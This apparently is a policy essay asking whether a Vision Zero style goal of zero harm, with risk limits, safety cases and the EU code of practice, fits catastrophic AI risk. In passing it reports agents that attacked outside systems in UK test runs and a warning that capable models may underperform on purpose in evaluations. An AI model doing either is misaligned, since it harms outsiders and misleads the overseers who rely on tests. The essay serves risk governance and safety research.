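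People can adopt a goal of zero before anyone has a good estimate of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues note, for example, that researchers have no relevant historical data on losing control of an AI system. The Swedish government likewise refused to predict when it would reach zero or at what cost. This advantage is limited, because a developer still needs to estimate risks to decide what to do first. Closing an agent's internet connection clearly removes some risk, but the developer has to estimate whether the next million dollars would do more good there or in blocking requests for help with biological weapons.

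### What ten quiet years would show

Sweden has about 200 road deaths a year. If its roads became a quarter more dangerous, about 50 more people would die in the first year, far too many for chance to explain. Planners can therefore tell fairly quickly whether they are getting closer to zero.

Catastrophes from AI would give no such signal. If the chance of one is *p* each year, the chance of ten years without any is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 90% for a yearly risk of 1% and 99% for a yearly risk of 0.1%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should, after ten years without a catastrophe, put 52% on the lower one, barely more than the 50% they started with. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

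Vision Zero's defenders concede that preventing everyday harm does not necessarily prevent catastrophes. They write that a nuclear plant can have dry floors, safe welding and little everyday radiation exposure and still be at risk of a meltdown, because preventing one takes quite different measures. They consider this less of a problem on the roads, where so many people die that planners have ample statistics for setting priorities. By their reasoning, counting deaths would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk from AI.

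A danger can be rare and still be manageable. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A single plane would have to fly constantly for about 114,000 years to cover a billion hours, so engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together. If two pumps each fail on one flight in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both fail on one flight in a million.

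AI developers can't do this calculation yet, because many of their safeguards are too new to have a record of how often they fail. The safeguards may also share weaknesses and fail together.

Smaller AI incidents could partly play the role that road deaths play in Vision Zero, if they begin in the same way as the disasters people want to prevent. Most large house fires start as small ones, so preventing small fires prevents large ones. But a fall from a ladder at a nuclear plant doesn't indicate that the reactor is unsafe. An AI agent that attacks strangers' software during a test seems more like the small fire, because a disaster could begin the same way.

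Agents acted against outsiders in ten of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs in July 2026. Suppose the institute made a fix, repeated the 122 runs and saw no such case. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of that result would be only about one in 34,000. The institute would therefore have strong evidence within days that the fix had an effect, whereas no number of years without a catastrophe could provide such evidence about catastrophic risk. But the test result would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 2.4%, and even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 attacks in a million tasks.

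This evidence is also easier to corrupt than a count of road deaths. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that highly capable models will probably be able to underperform on purpose in tests. The tests would then fail just when a model had become much more dangerous. Developers also keep most of the records, and a company with a goal of zero incidents would have the same reason to overlook one as a building firm with a goal of zero injuries has to overlook a gashed hand. Outsiders would therefore need access to the logs. The public databases of AI incidents won't replace those logs, because many depend on voluntary reports and may favour incidents that attracted attention.

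### Fifty years of temporary compromises

Two people may die in sixty years on the quiet Swedish road that doesn't yet have a barrier. That is a serious loss, but the country survives to build the barrier, and may build it sooner because of the deaths. Other industries have also learned from failures. Behrens and Özcan point out in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the United States introduced safety procedures for its federal dams in 1978, after several major dams had failed, including Teton Dam in 1976.

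A catastrophe that killed much of humanity, or left people unable to control AI systems, might leave nobody able to pass a law afterwards. For a loss of this kind, the total risk along the way matters too, not just whether the risk eventually gets close to zero.

If the risks of catastrophe in successive years are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅₀). Here are four invented paths for the annual risk.

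| Risk of a catastrophe each year | Total over 10 years | Total over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 10% | 39% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% every year | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% at first, rising by a tenth every year | 1.6% | 70% |

The path that starts at 1% and halves every year ends up safer than a constant 0.1%, even though it begins ten times as dangerous. This is the best argument for an aim that keeps people working after they have met a limit. But the aim achieves nothing unless the risk falls, and after ten years the rising path, the worst in the table, still looks better than the halving one. Developers on either path could sincerely say they were working toward zero. The rising path is quite plausible for AI, since each generation of models can do more damage unless safeguards improve faster than the models do.

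On the halving path, three-quarters of the total risk comes in the first two years. If developers waited those two years while researchers kept halving the risk, the total would drop from 2% to 0.5%. Waiting would help much less if the improvements came mostly from experience with systems in use, as they often have with cars.

Vision Zero stayed in place through three early years of rising road deaths. Governments might not be able to give an AI policy as much time to work, because its early years could be the most dangerous.

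### Whether to release a given model

Under Vision Zero, a road authority can rate a road as failing and leave it open. A developer that followed this practice would release a model it considered unsafe and promise to keep working on it. If the developer instead treated zero as a pass-fail limit, it could never release anything, because nobody can show that a frontier model carries no risk. A goal of zero doesn't help anyone choose between these extremes.

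Most of Sweden's roads existed before Vision Zero, and people needed them to get to work. A new AI model has no users yet, so if developers delay its release, people miss the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, which may be large, but lose nothing they already rely on. Release is therefore a convenient point for a pass-fail decision, which road authorities have only when they open a new road.

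Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three kinds of threshold that could settle such decisions.

| Threshold | What it measures | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Amount of calculation used in training | Easy to measure early | Very rough guide to danger |
| Capability | What the model can do | Easier to test than risk | Doesn't show how much harm will follow |
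| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Measures what people care about | Estimates are highly unreliable |

They recommend that companies first decide how much risk they would accept, use that to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then test mainly for those capabilities. The second step needs a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm.

Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Analysts expect ten groups a year to try to use the model to plan such an attack, and expect one in 100 to get past its safeguards. If the model raises such a group's chance of success by 5 percentage points, the added risk is 10 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.5 percentage points a year, which is five times the limit. The capability threshold is therefore a one-point increase in a group's chance of success,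 because 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 is 0.1%. A model that helps attackers more than this needs better safeguards before release. In this example, the safeguards would have to stop all but one group in 500.

These numbers are invented, and a real analyst would have to guess at several of them. The capability threshold falls to a tenth of a point if 100 groups try instead of ten, and rises to ten points if only one does. The method requires people to state their guesses, but it can't make those guesses accurate. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not be their sole basis, at least until the estimates improve.

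Koessler and colleagues also expect thresholds to discourage motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A company with an expensive new model ready for release will find it harder to accept a larger risk if it has already announced a limit. But it can still persuade itself that the risk is smaller than it is, and they list this incentive to produce low estimates among the arguments against thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set thresholds.

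### What companies and the EU require

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capability instead of risk, and companies have mostly done so. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold reflects whether harm is possible but often leaves out circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as who might want to attack.

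By early 2025, none of the five company frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and had set no criterion for risks from a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend).

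Government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable from nuclear plants, and operators have to prove that their plants meet the standard, whereas AI companies have mainly governed themselves. Behrens and Özcan report that American operators must keep the yearly risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000, and that the French limit is ten times as strict.

The European Union has moved part of the way toward the nuclear approach. Its AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by following the EU's code of practice or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

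The code's safety chapter concerns "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to specifying criteria for acceptable systemic risk, judging the model against them and deciding on that basis whether to continue developing, selling or using it. The code therefore requires a pass-fail decision, but each company sets its own criteria and could pass by making them lenient.

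Signatories also recognise that managing these risks will often require at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with less advanced methods (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). Like other rules based on the best available technology, this one lets a company comply even when the best safeguards aren't good enough.

### A limit that gets stricter

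A government could set a binding limit on risk from frontier AI and still require developers to keep reducing the risk below it, as radiation rules do. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions to the problems they list, so this version is only a sketch with invented numbers.

A regulator could limit the combined risk of catastrophe from all frontier AI to 0.1% a year. The limit has to cover all developers together because small risks add up. If 400 reactors each ran right at the American limit for the risk of core damage, a core would be damaged about every 25 years on average. With ten AI developers, each might therefore get a limit of 0.01% a year.

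Before training or releasing a model, a developer has to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues explain that reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. If the developer can say only that the yearly risk is between 0.001% and 0.1%, the regulator should judge the model by the higher figure and reject it. The developer can then reduce the risk or do research that narrows the range, either of which benefits the public.

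The regulator can work towards zero by setting dates for lowering the overall limit. If it halves the limit every five years and developers stay within it, the total risk over 50 years is about 1%, instead of 5% if the limit stayed the same. Sweden could replace the interim target it missed in 2007, but a developer that couldn't meet the next limit would have to withdraw models or stop training new ones.

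Some safety rules don't require estimating a probability. Ziosi and colleagues mention a typical safety engineering goal, that no single failure shall cause loss of life. A regulator could require that no single failure lets an AI agent reach systems outside its test. Inspectors could check this by assuming that each safeguard fails in turn and asking what else would stop the agent. Anthropic would have failed this check when it relied largely on the configuration of its test environments. Tingvall and Haworth's rule about foreseeable crashes similarly turns an unreachable goal of zero into something engineers can inspect.

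The 0.1% limit is the weakest part of the sketch. Koessler and colleagues would object that it makes permission depend directly on estimates that nobody can trust yet, and they seem right for now. The regulator would do better to use the 0.1% to choose capability thresholds, and to make those thresholds and the single-failure rule binding. Safety cases in other industries are often criticized for looking thorough but proving little, so the regulator would have to watch for that too. One country's limit also doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe that begins in another country.

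### Those who want only numbers

Some critics would keep a limit on risk but drop the goal of zero. Whoever releases a model accepts some risk, and a company that talks about zero can avoid saying how much. Collman and colleagues want developers to quantify their uncertainty, as NASA does, even if the number is a guess, and to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. An economist could add that once a model passes that test, further safety work should be done only if its benefits justify its cost.

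This is a good reason never to accept zero as a substitute for a number, but a weaker reason to give up the aim, because at the risks people usually discuss, the economist would want more safety work too. A 0.1% yearly chance of killing 1% of humanity amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year. At Sweden's official value of SEK 46.4 million per death, halving that risk would be worth almost SEK 1.9 trillion a year. The two approaches lead to different decisions only when the risk is tiny. If the yearly chance of the same catastrophe were one in 10 million, halving it would be worth about SEK 186 million a year, and the economist would reject a measure that cost more, as with the barrier on the quiet road.

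Yet an estimate of one in 10 million is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysts have made a serious mistake and that the true risk is 1% a year. That possibility alone adds an annual risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times their estimate. A developer that stops looking for errors once it has passed the test will probably never find the mistake.

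### Those who want a stop

Collman and colleagues think that if anyone created superintelligence with the field's present understanding, the most likely outcome would be disaster. They ask for numbers, and think honest estimates would reveal this. Others have proposed banning superintelligence. On this view, Vision Zero suits roads because a dangerous road can kill only a limited number of people before somebody fixes it. AI developers with the same aim but no limit on risk could carry on through the riskiest years while promising to do better.

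That is a decisive objection to using the aim by itself. It is weaker against a binding limit, since anyone who expects disaster must expect superintelligence to fail to meet a limit of 0.1%. If nobody can make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, nobody may build it, so the limit is in practice a ban. Unlike a permanent ban, a developer could lift it by producing the evidence. Supporters of a permanent ban may doubt that a regulator would reject a clever but mistaken safety case from a powerful company. Their opponents can answer that a permanent ban would also block a safe system and any cures and discoveries it might have brought.

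Under either rule, developers need to be able to afford to stop, because a company that can't pay its bills during a pause has a strong reason to conclude that its next model is within the limit. In an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could support a pause in training if one proved necessary. Collman and colleagues report that it had dropped that commitment by March 2025, although it still committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.
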